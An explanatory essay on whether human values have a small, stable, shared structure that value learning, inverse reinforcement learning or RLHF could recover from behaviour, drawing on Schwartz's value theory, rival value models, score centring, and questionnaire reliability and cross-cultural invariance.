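# Do human values have a stable, finite structure that a learning system could recover from behaviour?

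## What the question asks

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Writing those values out by hand looks unpromising, since even small errors in a specification can lead to bad results. Many researchers have therefore turned to value learning, in which a machine infers what people value from what they do or from how they compare options when asked.

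Learning values from behaviour can only work if some finite and lasting body of facts about a person predicts what that person will choose, and if a machine could acquire those facts. Critics state this assumption more readily than the people who rely on it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that alignment "presumes a sufficiently stable and identifiable set of human intentions or values". *The Specification Trap* (2025) finds a similar premise in methods that otherwise have little in common. They all suppose that a formal object, such as a reward function or a list of written principles, can capture what people value.

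It is harder to tell how common the assumption is among working researchers, because most of them don't state it. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 alignment papers and recorded how each one treated values. 79% of the papers didn't define or describe values, yet 90% treated them as measurable and 53% as static. The last figure deserves little weight, because the annotators agreed on that item only 51% of the time. The sample also over-represents one method, because the researchers built it from papers that cite four well-known works on training models with human feedback.

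### Four claims in one

The assumption bundles together four claims about people's values:

1. The set is small. A description of what a person values can be far shorter than a description of the person.
2. The set is stable. It lasts at least from the time a machine learns it to the time the machine acts on it.
3. People share it. What a machine learns from one group holds, in outline, for others.
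4. Behaviour reveals it. What people do, including what they say when someone asks them, contains enough information to pick out the right set from its rivals.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. In a town where everyone kept the same three values for life, a learner could still go wrong if habit, haste and bad arithmetic distorted people's actions so much that several different sets of three values fitted the evidence equally well. Or behaviour might reveal a person's values perfectly in March, but those values might change by autumn. How much a failure matters also depends on the system. An assistant that serves one person doesn't need shared values, but a company that pools many raters' judgements to train a single model for everybody relies heavily on them. Smart and colleagues found that 91% of the papers they reviewed did not refer to any specific group whose values the system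 should follow.

Großmann divides the difficulty differently, into a normative problem (what the target should be), an epistemic one (what people actually want and what actions will lead to) and a dynamic one (the target changes). Disagreement between people falls under the normative problem, and the gap between behaviour and values under the epistemic one. His scheme has no separate category for the number of values. That makes sense for a critic who asks whether a target exists, since a huge set of values could still be a target, but size matters a great deal for a learner with limited data. His normative problem also goes beyond all four claims, since even if a machine recovered somebody's values exactly, whether it should act on them would remain an open question.

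### Values, preferences and reward functions

Psychologists, economists and machine-learning researchers mean different things when they talk about what people value. Suppose a manager offers Ruth, a nurse, overtime on the night of her son's school play, and she goes to the play instead.

A psychologist would describe Ruth's values, meaning the broad goals she treats as important across situations and ranks against one another. She puts caring for the people close to her above wealth or achievement. This description applies beyond that evening, to her holidays and her choice of where to live. It is less specific about the evening itself, because the overtime pay would also go towards her son's upbringing, and a mother with the same ranking might have worked the shift for his sake.

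An economist would say that Ruth has a preference, which is a ranking of one particular option over another. She prefers the play to the shift at that rate of pay. Economists call this a revealed preference because they infer it from her choice. It tells us which option she ranked higher that evening but almost nothing else, and it might reverse if the pay doubled. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a "thin" concept because it contains only the idea that one thing is better than another, with no account of why. The paper contrasts it with "thick" concepts such as health or honesty, which both describe and evaluate, and argues that people construct their preferences from such concepts as choices come up.

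A machine-learning researcher would fit a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number for how good it is for the agent. A model of Ruth might assign numbers to an hour in the school hall, an hour on the ward, a larger bank balance and a disappointed child. It would add up the numbers for each course of action and predict that she takes the one with the highest total, or usually does. The rule is exact, and it predicts what Ruth will do on evenings she has never faced. But a rule that gives her son's happiness a high number and a rule that gives tiring work a low number both predict that she goes to the play.

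Alignment papers often run these senses together. Smart and colleagues found that 82% of the alignment papers in their sample used preferences as a stand-in for values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that researchers similarly use "reward" to mean the desirability of a state, a biological signal that promotes learning, or a goal. The confusion matters because evidence about one sense may not apply to another. If surveys find that people in fifty countries recognise the same ten values, that supports a claim about broad goals, but it doesn't show that any reward function predicts how Ruth spends her evenings. Likewise, someone who reverses a preference when an experimenter rewords the options has shown an unstable preference, but their values may not have changed.

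### Three meanings of "finite"

The claim that values are finite is trivially true in one sense. Brains are finite, so a finite table could list what Ruth would do in every situation she could tell apart from another. But a learner could never observe enough of her life to fill in the table. A comment under the essay *What is ambitious value learning?* makes a more refined argument of the same kind. In response to the complaint that people have no true utility function (a rule that scores outcomes so that better ones score higher), the commenter argues that one could in theory rank every sequence of actions open to a person, take the best, and find a utility function that makes it optimal. This is correct if such a ranking exists, but it does not show how long the function would be or how anyone would find it.

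A second meaning is that there are only a few kinds of value. Shalom Schwartz's theory, the best known in psychology, originally listed ten. Ten values can be ranked without ties in 3,628,800 ways, so 22 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to identify any person's ranking if the answers were accurate.

Value learning also needs values to be finite in a third sense, that a short description can predict a person's choices. A short list of values is not enough. Ruth and a colleague could rank ten values identically and still answer every overtime offer differently, because the ranking leaves out how much money outweighs how much of a child's disappointment, and what each of them counts as caring for a child. A short description might also predict choices well without mentioning anything we would recognise as a value. It might rely heavily on hours since the last sleep, for example.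 And if the shortest accurate description of Ruth's choices were as long as a description of her brain, a machine might as well copy the brain. Some critics go further and argue that "values" are only descriptions that observers apply to behaviour, so their number depends on how finely the observer wants to describe it.

### A stable list and a stable ranking

Stability can likewise refer to the list of values that people hold or to one person's ranking of them, and the ranking can change while the list stays the same. Ruth might rank adventure first at 22, her son first at 35 and security first at 60, without any value entering or leaving the list. A system that relied on her ranking at 22 would misjudge her priorities later, even though its list of values would still be correct.

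*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this separation into its definitions. It starts with a finite set of values, adds a "grounding" that scores how far any given thing promotes each value, and then defines a particular agent's value system as an ordering. Including the grounding is useful because it can change too. Großmann points out that views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech have shifted within decades, and he concludes that the target moves. He is right, but his examples don't show which part changed. People may have dropped a value, ranked it lower, or kept its rank and changed their minds about which acts violate it.

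Preferences can also change when values have not. If Ruth learns that the play is on twice, she may take the shift on the first night. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish this kind of change, which comes from learning something, from genuine value change, where the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one. Some commenters on *What is ambitious value learning?* worry that a person's considered goals may depend on the order in which they hear arguments. If so, there may be no settled fact today about what the person would value after reflection.

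### How a machine would learn values

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes value learning as the challenge of building systems that first learn human values and then act on them. The ambitious version aims to find a utility function that captures what people care about, so that a machine more capable than they are could pursue it and leave them better off than their own efforts would. Imitation cannot achieve this, because a machine that copies a person can at best equal that person. To do better, it needs to know which of the person's choices were mistakes, so it needs a theory of their mistakes as well as of their values.

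Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the classic technique for recovering values from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning begins with a reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined IRL as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In a typical procedure, the learner guesses a reward function, works out how an agent that pursued it would act, compares the result with what the person did, adjusts the guess and repeats. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the example of an expert who demonstrates routes through a city. A learner that copies the expert would reproduce the turns, while an IRL learner would look for the reward function that best explains them, which might penalise tolls or heavy traffic. Ng and Russell recognised that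 the main difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. They favoured those under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Armstrong and Mindermann later proved that the problem is worse when the person may be irrational in unknown ways.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the version of learning from behaviour that developers apply to chatbots. They start with a language model that already gives passable answers, usually after some training on examples. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers use these comparisons to fit a second model, the reward model, whose scores predict which answer people will choose, and they train the chatbot to produce answers that score well (*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025)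 describes this process). The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes people's judgements as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous.

The success of RLHF is weaker evidence for the four claims than it may seem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters usually judge something narrow, such as how well an answer follows the instructions, and that a model of those judgements will probably not carry over to other contexts. Smart and colleagues quote one team acknowledging that the judgements came from "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

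### Why a record of past choices is not enough

Suppose a machine had a complete record of Ruth's choices, and the school then announced that it would stream the next play, so she could watch it from the ward. Nothing in the record would cover this option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider the general case of a list of comparisons between possible futures. They conclude that such a list would take up enormous space and give "little to no action guidance in novel choice situations". They think reward and utility functions are useful in practice largely because they are compact.

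IRL researchers make the same case for their method. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a policy copied from an expert is tied to the conditions in which the expert worked, whereas a reward function can in principle carry over to new ones. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A small set therefore matters for more than storage, because a machine can extend a short rule to an evening it has never seen, provided it has found the right rule. A rule can fit the data and still be the wrong one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function explains this by a liking for apples. Another gives a score of one to exactly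 that sequence of purchases, which fits just as well but is useless for predicting the next trip to the shop.

Sotala argues that a utility function is the wrong definition of human values. The standard construction starts from preferences between pairs of options and treats whatever produces them as a black box. He thinks this leaves out four things. The first is inner conflict, as when an addict wants a drug but also wants not to want it. In an experiment he cites, three-year-olds knew they would get the treats from whichever tray they did not point at, but they still frequently pointed at the tray with five treats instead of the one with two. A record of their choices would show a preference for fewer treats. The construction also ignores experience, including the difference between wanting and liking something, which depend on distinct brain processes. It has no model of how values change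 and no way to extend existing values to new circumstances.

He illustrates this last point with American law, which traditionally held that a landowner also owned the air above the land, to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. In Sotala's view, landowners lost little by the change, and it made a new kind of travel possible. A learner that had recorded the preference for unlimited ownership but not the reasons behind it could not have reached that judgement.

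The four objections are not equally strong. The essay on ambitious value learning allows the utility function to depend on a person's whole history, so it can accommodate tastes that change with experience. A reward function built on suitable features, such as quiet or the freedom to build, might also have handled the aeroplane case. But somebody has to pick those features, and a list of choices alone does not supply them. Sotala proposes that values are concepts that carry a positive or negative feeling because people have come to associate them with reward. A learner would first map what a person finds rewarding, then work out which concepts have taken on that feeling. He concedes that the proposal is not yet specific enough to make new predictions. Still, a learner following it would look for the right sort of fact. Ruth's choice on the night fits both wanting to see her son and wanting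 him to see her there, but whether she would take the shift once the school streams the play depends on which of these was her reason.

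## How value inventories are built and how many values they find

Psychologists usually measure values with a value inventory, a questionnaire that scores how important each item on a fixed list of values is to a person. They seldom observe the person's choices, such as whether to work overtime or attend a school play. To find out how many values people have, a researcher picks the items, collects ratings, usually corrects for people who rate everything high, and then works out which ratings rise and fall together across people. Decisions at every step affect whether the researcher ends up with, say, ten values or six.

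### From a list to a map

Milton Rokeach, whose inventory set the pattern for many later ones, asked people to rank two lists of 18 values. One list held "terminal" values, which were end states a person might want, such as salvation or world peace, and the other held "instrumental" values, which were ways of behaving, such as being honest or logical. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) describes how Rokeach gathered a vast number of values from the literature, from interviews in Michigan and from words for personality traits, then cut the list until the remaining values differed as much as possible in meaning and correlated as little as possible. He later judged it unlikely that any smaller number of factors could replace the 36. This is to be expected, because factor analysis shortens a list by finding items that correlate, and Rokeach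 had picked items that mostly didn't.

According to *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018), Schwartz and his colleague Wolfgang Bilsky found that Rokeach's 36 values fell into seven or eight types when grouped by the goals behind them. In *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* (1990), Schwartz and Bilsky reported that the seven types that had earlier appeared in Germany and Israel also appeared in Australia, Finland, Hong Kong, Spain and the United States. Their number is smaller than Rokeach's because they counted groups of values with similar goals, while he counted every value he could not merge with another without losing something.

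Schwartz derived ten types of value from a theory of where values come from, then chose items for his own inventory to represent them. In his account, people form their values in response to three things that every society has to deal with: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of social life, and the survival of groups. Conformity, for example, comes from the last two, because people who live together have to restrain impulses that would hurt others. Of the inventory's 56 items, 52 represent the ten types and four represent a possible eleventh, spirituality. Broad types got more items than narrow ones, so universalism has eight and hedonism has two.

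Respondents rate each item as a guiding principle in their lives, from 7 (supreme importance) down to 0 (not important), with −1 for values they oppose. Schwartz preferred ratings to Rokeach's rankings because people who rank values have to separate ones that matter equally to them and have no way to reject one. However, people use the rating scale differently. Ruth might give almost everything a 6 while a colleague with the same priorities gives almost everything a 4. To reduce this problem, respondents first read through each list and pick out their most and least important values, which anchors the scale. Researchers usually also "centre" the ratings by subtracting each person's average from each of their scores. If Ruth averages 5.5 and gives helpfulness a 6, her centred score is 0.5. A colleague who averages 3.5 and gives helpfulness a 4 gets the same score.

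The last step is to look for a pattern. In each sample, Schwartz computed the correlation between every pair of items and used a technique called smallest space analysis to place the items as points on a flat map, with highly correlated items close together. He counted a region of the map as evidence for a type of value if at least 70% of the items in it were ones he had judged in advance to be possible expressions of that type. The number of types found therefore depends on the theory a researcher uses to draw the regions, although the positions of the points limit where the boundaries can go.

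### The circle

The ten values fall into four higher-order groups:

- **Self-transcendence:** universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) and benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to).
- **Conservation:** tradition (respect for inherited customs), conformity (restraint of acts that would upset others or break social rules) and security (safety and stability).
- **Self-enhancement:** power (status and control over people and resources) and achievement (success by social standards).
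- **Openness to change:** self-direction (independent thought and action) and stimulation (novelty and excitement).

The tenth value, hedonism (pleasure for oneself), belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

Schwartz also predicted how the values would be arranged on the map. Pursuing personal success tends to get in the way of helping other people, so achievement should lie opposite benevolence. Someone who follows inherited customs has less room for novelty, so tradition should lie opposite stimulation. Values that share a motive should be neighbours. Power and achievement both involve social superiority, achievement and hedonism both centre on one's own satisfaction, and hedonism and stimulation both aim at pleasant arousal. The chain continues through the other values to security, which connects back to power because both involve controlling threats, so the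 theory predicts a circle.

*Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992) presented evidence for this arrangement from 20 countries. Two years later Schwartz had 97 samples from 44 countries, with 25,863 respondents. Of these samples, 83 were made up of teachers or university students, and he limits the test to contemporary literate cultures. Openness to change lay opposite conservation in 96 of the 97 samples, and self-enhancement lay opposite self-transcendence in 94. All ten values formed separate regions in only 29% of samples. The most common result, in 39%, was eight separate regions with the other two values mixed together. When a value was allowed to share a region with a predicted neighbour, all ten appeared in 84% of samples.

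That allowance makes a large difference, so it matters whether it is fair. Schwartz defends it by saying that values form a continuum and that the borders between neighbours are a matter of convenience. When Ruth is polite to a difficult aunt, she may be acting from benevolence, conformity or both, and no sharp line separates the two motives. If Schwartz is right, neighbouring values should sometimes merge on the map. This defence can excuse many failures, but a region that mixed values from opposite sides of the circle would still count against the theory. Each of the ten values stood alone or with its predicted neighbours in at least 94% of samples. Spirituality, by contrast, formed a region in only 42% of samples, even under a looser criterion, and Schwartz concluded that it was not a reliable type across cultures.

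### From ten values to nineteen

Researchers can divide a continuum of values into as many parts as they find useful. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) quote Schwartz's 1992 remark that his "partitioning of the space is arbitrary". They observe that later studies still treated the ten values as separate entities, and propose a finer division into 19.

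They decided where to divide the values by looking for distinct ideas inside each definition and checking them against maps from 344 samples in 83 countries. They split six of the ten values. For example, self-direction became freedom of thought and freedom of action, and universalism became concern for equality and justice, protection of nature, and tolerance. They also added two values, face (maintaining one's public image and avoiding humiliation) and humility. The 1992 inventory already contained items for both, but Schwartz had classed them under power and tradition.

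The finer division can be useful. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in Italy, Spain and Germany that separated the security of society from personal security. People who cared more about the security of society were more likely to think that immigration had bad consequences, but how much they cared about personal security did not predict their views. A single security score would have hidden this difference. The best number of values for a machine to use may therefore depend on which opinions or actions it has to predict.

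To test the 19 values, Schwartz and colleagues wrote 57 short descriptions of people, three for each value, and asked 6,059 respondents in ten countries how similar each person was to them. They specified in advance which descriptions reflected which value, then used confirmatory factor analysis to measure how well that assignment reproduced the correlations between answers. By one common index, where .90 counts as acceptable, the first version scored .869 among respondents who answered on a six-point scale. They then dropped nine descriptions and moved another to a different value, which raised the score to .915. The revised version scored .892 among respondents who answered on an 11-point scale. Some of the improvement was bound to happen, because they chose and tested the changes using the same answers.

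The 19 values were distinct from one another, since the correlations between the factors averaged below .20 and none exceeded .80. But benevolence and universalism appeared in the reverse of their predicted order around the circle in all 15 samples. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) later reported in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* that the revised questionnaire measured the 19 values and four higher-order groups among 9,590 Chinese respondents.

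The three counts are compatible if the 19 values combine into the ten and the ten into the four groups. In *A Hierarchical Structure of Basic Human Values*, Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) tested this on nine of the same samples, with face and humility as extra values at the middle level. The fit was slightly under the threshold on the index above (.884) but acceptable on another. They accepted the model because the first index tends to fall for complicated models. Their result supports the hierarchy but isn't an independent replication.

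A shorter questionnaire can also reduce the number of values found. The European Social Survey uses a version with only 21 items, and *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that studies of those data could separate only seven values, after merging some neighbouring ones. The drop from ten values to seven reflects the shorter questionnaire rather than a change in the values people hold.

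### How much of the opposition comes from the scoring?

Centring creates a difficulty for any claim that values conflict. Imagine ten scores that have nothing to do with one another, each with variance *v*. Once we subtract each person's average, the variance of each score falls to 0.9*v*, and the covariance between any two becomes −0.1*v*. The correlation is the second number divided by the first:

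−0.1*v* / 0.9*v* = −1/9 ≈ −0.11

With *k* scores instead of ten, the correlation is −1/(*k* − 1). It is negative because each person's centred scores add up to zero, so a score above the average requires others below it. Ten scores that all correlated equally with one another before centring would also end up correlating at −0.11. Centring therefore produces some of the opposition between values.

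Rokeach's rankings have the same property, because a value can only move up the list if another moves down. If people ranked his 18 values at random, the average correlation between two values would be −1/17, or about −0.06. In *On the relative importance of personal values*, Bilsky, Gollan and colleagues point out that the instruments used to validate Schwartz's theory did not measure relative importance directly, so they used computerised paired comparisons. Adding up each value's wins in such comparisons has the same problem, since a win for one value is a loss for another.

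In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (2016), Borg and Bardi compared centred and uncentred ratings in six samples, the largest of which covered 54,673 adults in 29 European countries. Before centring, most correlations between the ten values were positive, with averages between .16 and .39. Among 327 British psychology students, every pair correlated positively, so students who gave higher ratings to power did not tend to give lower ratings to universalism or benevolence.

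Centring makes the circle look rounder and the oppositions look stronger, but it doesn't create the basic order. If centring makes ten unrelated scores all correlate at −0.11, every score is equally far from every other, so the arithmetic can't explain why power keeps appearing next to achievement. Borg and Bardi also found the circle in the uncentred ratings, where values on opposite sides often have weak positive correlations instead of negative ones. The centred ratings fitted a perfect circle better in all six samples, but when the values could be placed freely, the uncentred ratings fitted slightly better in all six.

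The case for 19 values doesn't depend on centring either. Schwartz and colleagues used uncentred ratings for both their maps and their factor analyses. In the factor analyses, they accounted for people who rate everything high by adding a factor that affected all the items equally. With centred scores, each person's last score can be worked out from the others, and Gómez and Carvajal (2012) explain in *Factor analysis of ipsative data* that classical factor analysis cannot handle such data.

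Defenders of centring reply that researchers ought to measure relative importance. Borg and Bardi quote Schwartz's argument that trade-offs between values influence what people do. Suppose Ruth gives achievement a 6 and benevolence a 7, while a colleague gives achievement a 6 and benevolence a 4. They score achievement the same, but would probably make different choices when the two values conflict. Rudnev (2020), in *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values*, likewise connects centring (which he calls ipsatization) with the definition of values, which emphasises that they are ordered. On this view, the −0.11 is a consequence of measuring priorities, because values can't all come first.

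This is a good reason to use centred scores when the question is what someone will give up. But it also means that we can learn very little about people from a small negative correlation between two centred values. Centring may also discard useful information. In the European data, Borg and Bardi found that a person's average rating correlated at .22 with having a sense of direction in life and at .24 with feeling positive about oneself. They suggest that the average partly reflects how strongly values guide a person overall. Another possible explanation is that some people give favourable answers to every question, including those about themselves. Either way, the average captures a lot of the variation, since it was almost identical to the single dimension that best summarised the ten values, which accounted for 27% to 46% of the variation, depending on the sample.

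### Rival counts

Other researchers have arrived at different numbers. The table leaves out Rokeach and Schwartz.

| Model | Count | What it was built from |
|---|---|---|
| Allport and Vernon's study of values | 6 types | Eduard Spranger's theory of types of people |
| Gouveia's functional theory | 6 types, 18 items | Human needs combined with kinds of goals |
| Wicker's goal clusters | 6 matched to Schwartz's types | Statistical grouping of large sets of goals |
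| Social value orientation | 3 types | How people divide points between themselves and another person |
| Inglehart's early model | 1 dimension | Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs |
| Inglehart and Welzel's map | 2 dimensions | Answers to international values surveys |
| Hofstede's cultural dimensions | 4, later 6 | Research at the computer company IBM |
| Moral foundations theory | 5, in some versions 6 | Common themes in anthropology and evolutionary psychology |

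Valdiney Gouveia's theory is the closest to Schwartz's. It sorts values into six types, according to whether they express needs for survival or for thriving and whether they serve personal, social or central goals (central goals lie between the other two). Vilar (2020) notes in *A cross-cultural investigation of the Functional Theory of Human Values* that most research on the theory came from Brazil, and he found support for its structure in 20 countries. Hanel and colleagues show that Gouveia's "excitement" closely resembles Schwartz's stimulation and hedonism, his "promotion" resembles achievement and power, and his "normative" values resemble tradition and conformity. Schwartz has objected that the theory isn't distinct from his own. The most obvious difference in content is that Gouveia's theory has no explicit place for self-direction.

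The overlap between Schwartz's and Gouveia's theories is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. Hanel and colleagues explain that Schwartz built on Rokeach's 36 values and that Gouveia also built explicitly on earlier models. Researchers who start from the same list tend to end up with similar families of values.

Taxonomies of human goals offer a more independent check. In 1984, Wicker and colleagues, working from theories of motivation, used statistical methods to sort large sets of goals. Schwartz matched six of the resulting clusters and factors to his own types, pairing "competitive ambition" with power and "interpersonal concern" with benevolence, for example. He takes this as support for his theory, and it does show that his types can accommodate theirs. But his comparison lists no match for tradition, conformity or security. Perhaps people don't think of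 obeying rules or keeping customs as goals. If so, a list of goals and a list of guiding principles will differ even when both describe the same people accurately.

Inglehart and Hofstede mainly wanted to explain how societies differ. Ronald Inglehart's early model has a single scale that runs from materialism (a concern with physical and economic security) to postmaterialism (a concern with freedom and self-expression). He and Christian Welzel later placed countries on a map with two scales, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. These small numbers don't imply that individuals have only one or two values, because a couple of dimensions may describe how Sweden differs from Pakistan without describing how two Swedish neighbours differ. Similarly, Schwartz's ten values for individuals don't contradict his separate theory of cultures,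 which, as Hanel and colleagues explain, regroups the values from his individual theory into seven cultural orientations.

Moral foundations theory is narrower. Its original five foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) are grounds on which people judge actions right or wrong, so pleasure and personal success are outside its scope. Social value orientation is narrower still, sorting people by whether they try to do better than another person, do well for themselves, or get a good and equal result for both. Hanel and colleagues point out that these types don't capture values such as security or tradition.

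Most of these models differ in how finely they divide values, which values they cover, or whether they describe people or countries. These differences don't require any disagreement about what a person cares about, but some others do. If independence of thought is a basic value, as Schwartz believes, Gouveia's list leaves one out. Hanel and colleagues judge that two of Spranger's types, the aesthetic and the theoretical, are more distinct from Schwartz's values than the rest, because Schwartz doesn't explicitly separate artistic and intellectual interests. For example, a person who would give up money, status and company to write music does not fit neatly into any of Schwartz's ten categories.

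### Values that nobody put on the list

An inventory can only find values that its authors put in. If no item mentions revenge, the resulting map of values won't have a region for it, however much people care about revenge. Schwartz recognised this problem and tried to address it in several ways. He reports that he could classify virtually all the items on other researchers' lists, from several cultures, under one of his ten types. This is somewhat reassuring, but he was sorting the items into his own categories.

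In a stronger test, Schwartz encouraged his collaborators to add anything important in their culture that his list had missed. Researchers in ten countries added up to ten values each, and nearly all of these fell in the region the theory predicted. Chastity fell within tradition, for example, and cleverness within achievement. The exception came from Poland, where four values about good citizenship formed their own region between security and conformity among teachers, though they fell within security among students.

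This test could have found a missing type of value only if local researchers had thought of it and added several items that expressed it. The program has to put every item somewhere on the map, and one new item can't form a region by itself.

This can happen even to a value on the original list, such as health. Schwartz included a single item about being healthy and expected it to belong with security. Schwartz and colleagues later found that it lay far from security in 45% of 255 samples. They suggested that health might be a separate value whose meaning varies between cultures, but their list of 19 values does not include it.

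Schwartz also checked his maps for empty spaces, which could indicate missing values. When he removed all the items for one of the four higher-order groups, a hole appeared. The complete maps had no large holes, so he inferred, without claiming proof, that no major part of the circle was missing. This test works best for gaps as large as the groups he removed. A missing narrow value between two neighbours might leave no visible gap. A missing value unrelated to either of the two main oppositions might not leave one either, because the map has only two dimensions and the gap would lie along a third.

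The lexical approach also reduces the theorist's influence. Researchers collect a language's words for values from a dictionary, ask people to rate them, and look for factors, which are groups of words whose ratings go together. Rokeach partly used this approach when he drew on words for personality traits. The method could turn up values that no psychologist had thought to include, but researchers still have to decide which words name values and how many factors to keep. The results also depend on how many words the language has for each concern. A concern with twenty near-synonyms will easily produce a factor, while one that speakers express with a single word, or only in whole sentences, may produce none.

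## Whether the questionnaires are reliable and comparable across cultures

A questionnaire could list every value that matters and still give misleading scores. If Ruth filled it in twice in one morning and got two different rankings, at least one would be wrong. Psychologists treat this as a problem of reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that is not measurement error. If Ruth and a nurse in Seoul understood a question differently, their scores could also differ because of the wording rather than their values. A questionnaire avoids this problem if it has measurement invariance, meaning it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups.

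### Why short scales do badly

Internal consistency is the extent to which items meant to measure the same value agree with one another in a single sitting. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. If a scale has *k* items with equal variances and an average correlation of *r*, then

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Two items that correlate at 0.35 therefore give

(2 × 0.35) / (1 + 0.35) = 0.70 / 1.35 ≈ 0.52

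If this alpha is taken as an estimate of reliability, nearly half of the variation in the score is error. Each answer reflects both the value and unrelated things, such as odd wording or a slip of the pen. These errors tend to cancel out over many answers, but not over two. Five items with the same correlation would give an alpha of 0.73, and ten would give 0.84. Two items would have to correlate at 0.54 to reach 0.70, a common rule of thumb.

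Noise also makes real relationships look weaker. If a perfectly measured value correlated at 0.40 with some behaviour, a questionnaire score for that value with a reliability of 0.52 would correlate with the behaviour at only about 0.29 (0.40 times the square root of 0.52).

The European Social Survey asks its values questions after a face-to-face interview of about an hour, so it has room for only 21 items. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing values back in*, explain that this leaves two items for each of Schwartz's ten values, plus a third for universalism, and that the designers reworded some items to cover more ideas. Two items about different parts of a broad value won't correlate strongly, which lowers alpha. Asking almost the same question twice would raise alpha, but the score would then cover only part of the value. Alpha can therefore be low even if people would give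 exactly the same answers a week later.

A high alpha calls for the same caution. In the Chinese study by Wang and colleagues, which used three items per value, alpha ranged from 0.47 for humility to 0.81 for protecting nature, but reached 0.90 for the self-transcendence group as a whole. The formula for alpha implies an average correlation of only about 0.33 among that group's 18 items, so the high alpha reflects the number of items more than how strongly they correlate.

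### Asking the same people again a few minutes later

Retest reliability is how closely people's scores agree when they answer the same questionnaire twice. If the interval is short, their values have little time to change, so most of the disagreement must come from the measurement.

*Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* (Liang, Glover and Hawkins, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 people ranked Schwartz's ten values twice during one online session. Another 100 people twice completed a best-worst scaling task, in which a person sees a few values at a time and picks the most and the least important. The task had 11 sets of five or six values, arranged so that each value came up six times. The researchers scored each value by subtracting the number of times a person picked it as least important from the number of times they picked it as most important,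 then dividing the result by six. Sorting the ten scores gives a ranking.

Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs of values that kept their order minus the share that switched. A tau of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement beyond chance. The average tau was 0.47 for ranking and 0.69 for best-worst scaling. Ten values make 45 pairs, so a tau of 0.47 means that about 12 pairs switched order within minutes. People were least consistent about the middle of the list. The value in sixth place changed for 81% of them, and the value in first place changed for 54%.

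Part of this instability came from a deliberate change of wording. Some participants saw a value's name on one occasion ("benevolence") and examples of it on the other ("helpful, honest, forgiving"). The agreement between their two sets of answers was 0.31 for ranking and 0.41 for best-worst scaling, compared with 0.55 and 0.82 among people who saw the same wording twice. Although everyone had seen a table matching the names to the examples before starting, people rated benevolence higher when they saw the examples, and security higher when they saw the name rather than "clean, national security, social order".

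Liang and colleagues attribute the advantage of best-worst scaling to the ease of picking extremes, but it probably has other causes too. People made 22 choices in best-worst scaling and only a single ordering in the ranking task, and they took 8.6 minutes on average instead of 4.6, so errors had more chances to cancel out. The values within each best-worst set also always appeared in the same order, while the ranking task shuffled its list, so anyone who tended to choose from the top would have looked more consistent in best-worst scaling. The reliability estimates for both methods may be too high, because people could remember their answers from a few minutes earlier.

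Still, 0.82 is encouraging for a machine that has to learn one person's priorities. With enough simple questions, worded the same way each time, most of the ranking comes out the same twice. The drop to 0.41 is less encouraging because it suggests that much of what the questions measure is a reaction to particular words, and every translation changes those words.

### What has to match before countries can be compared

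Tests of measurement invariance rest on a simple model of how a person answers an item:

answer = intercept + loading × value + error

The loading is how much the answer rises when the person holds the value one point more strongly. The intercept is the item's starting level, which reflects how readily people agree with the item for reasons unrelated to how strongly they hold the value. Researchers usually test three increasingly strict levels of invariance in order.

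| Level | What must be the same in every group | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items go with which value | Saying that the questionnaire picks out the same set of values |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Comparing how values relate to other things, such as age or voting |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Comparing average scores |

Imagine two countries where people value security equally, at an average of 4 on a six-point scale. The questionnaire measures security with two items, one about living in a safe neighbourhood and one about having a strong state. All the loadings are 1. In the first country both intercepts are 0, so both items average 4 and the security score is 4. The second country recently got rid of its secret police, and people there react badly to the phrase "strong state". They rate that item 0.8 lower than people in the first country who care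 about security just as much. That item therefore averages 3.2, and the security score is (4 + 3.2) / 2 = 3.6. A researcher comparing the two scores would wrongly conclude that people in the second country value security 0.4 points less.

Correlations within the second country, such as one between valuing security and opposing immigration, wouldn't change, because the phrase lowers everyone's answer by the same amount. Metric invariance is therefore enough for studying what goes along with a value, but not for comparing averages across countries.

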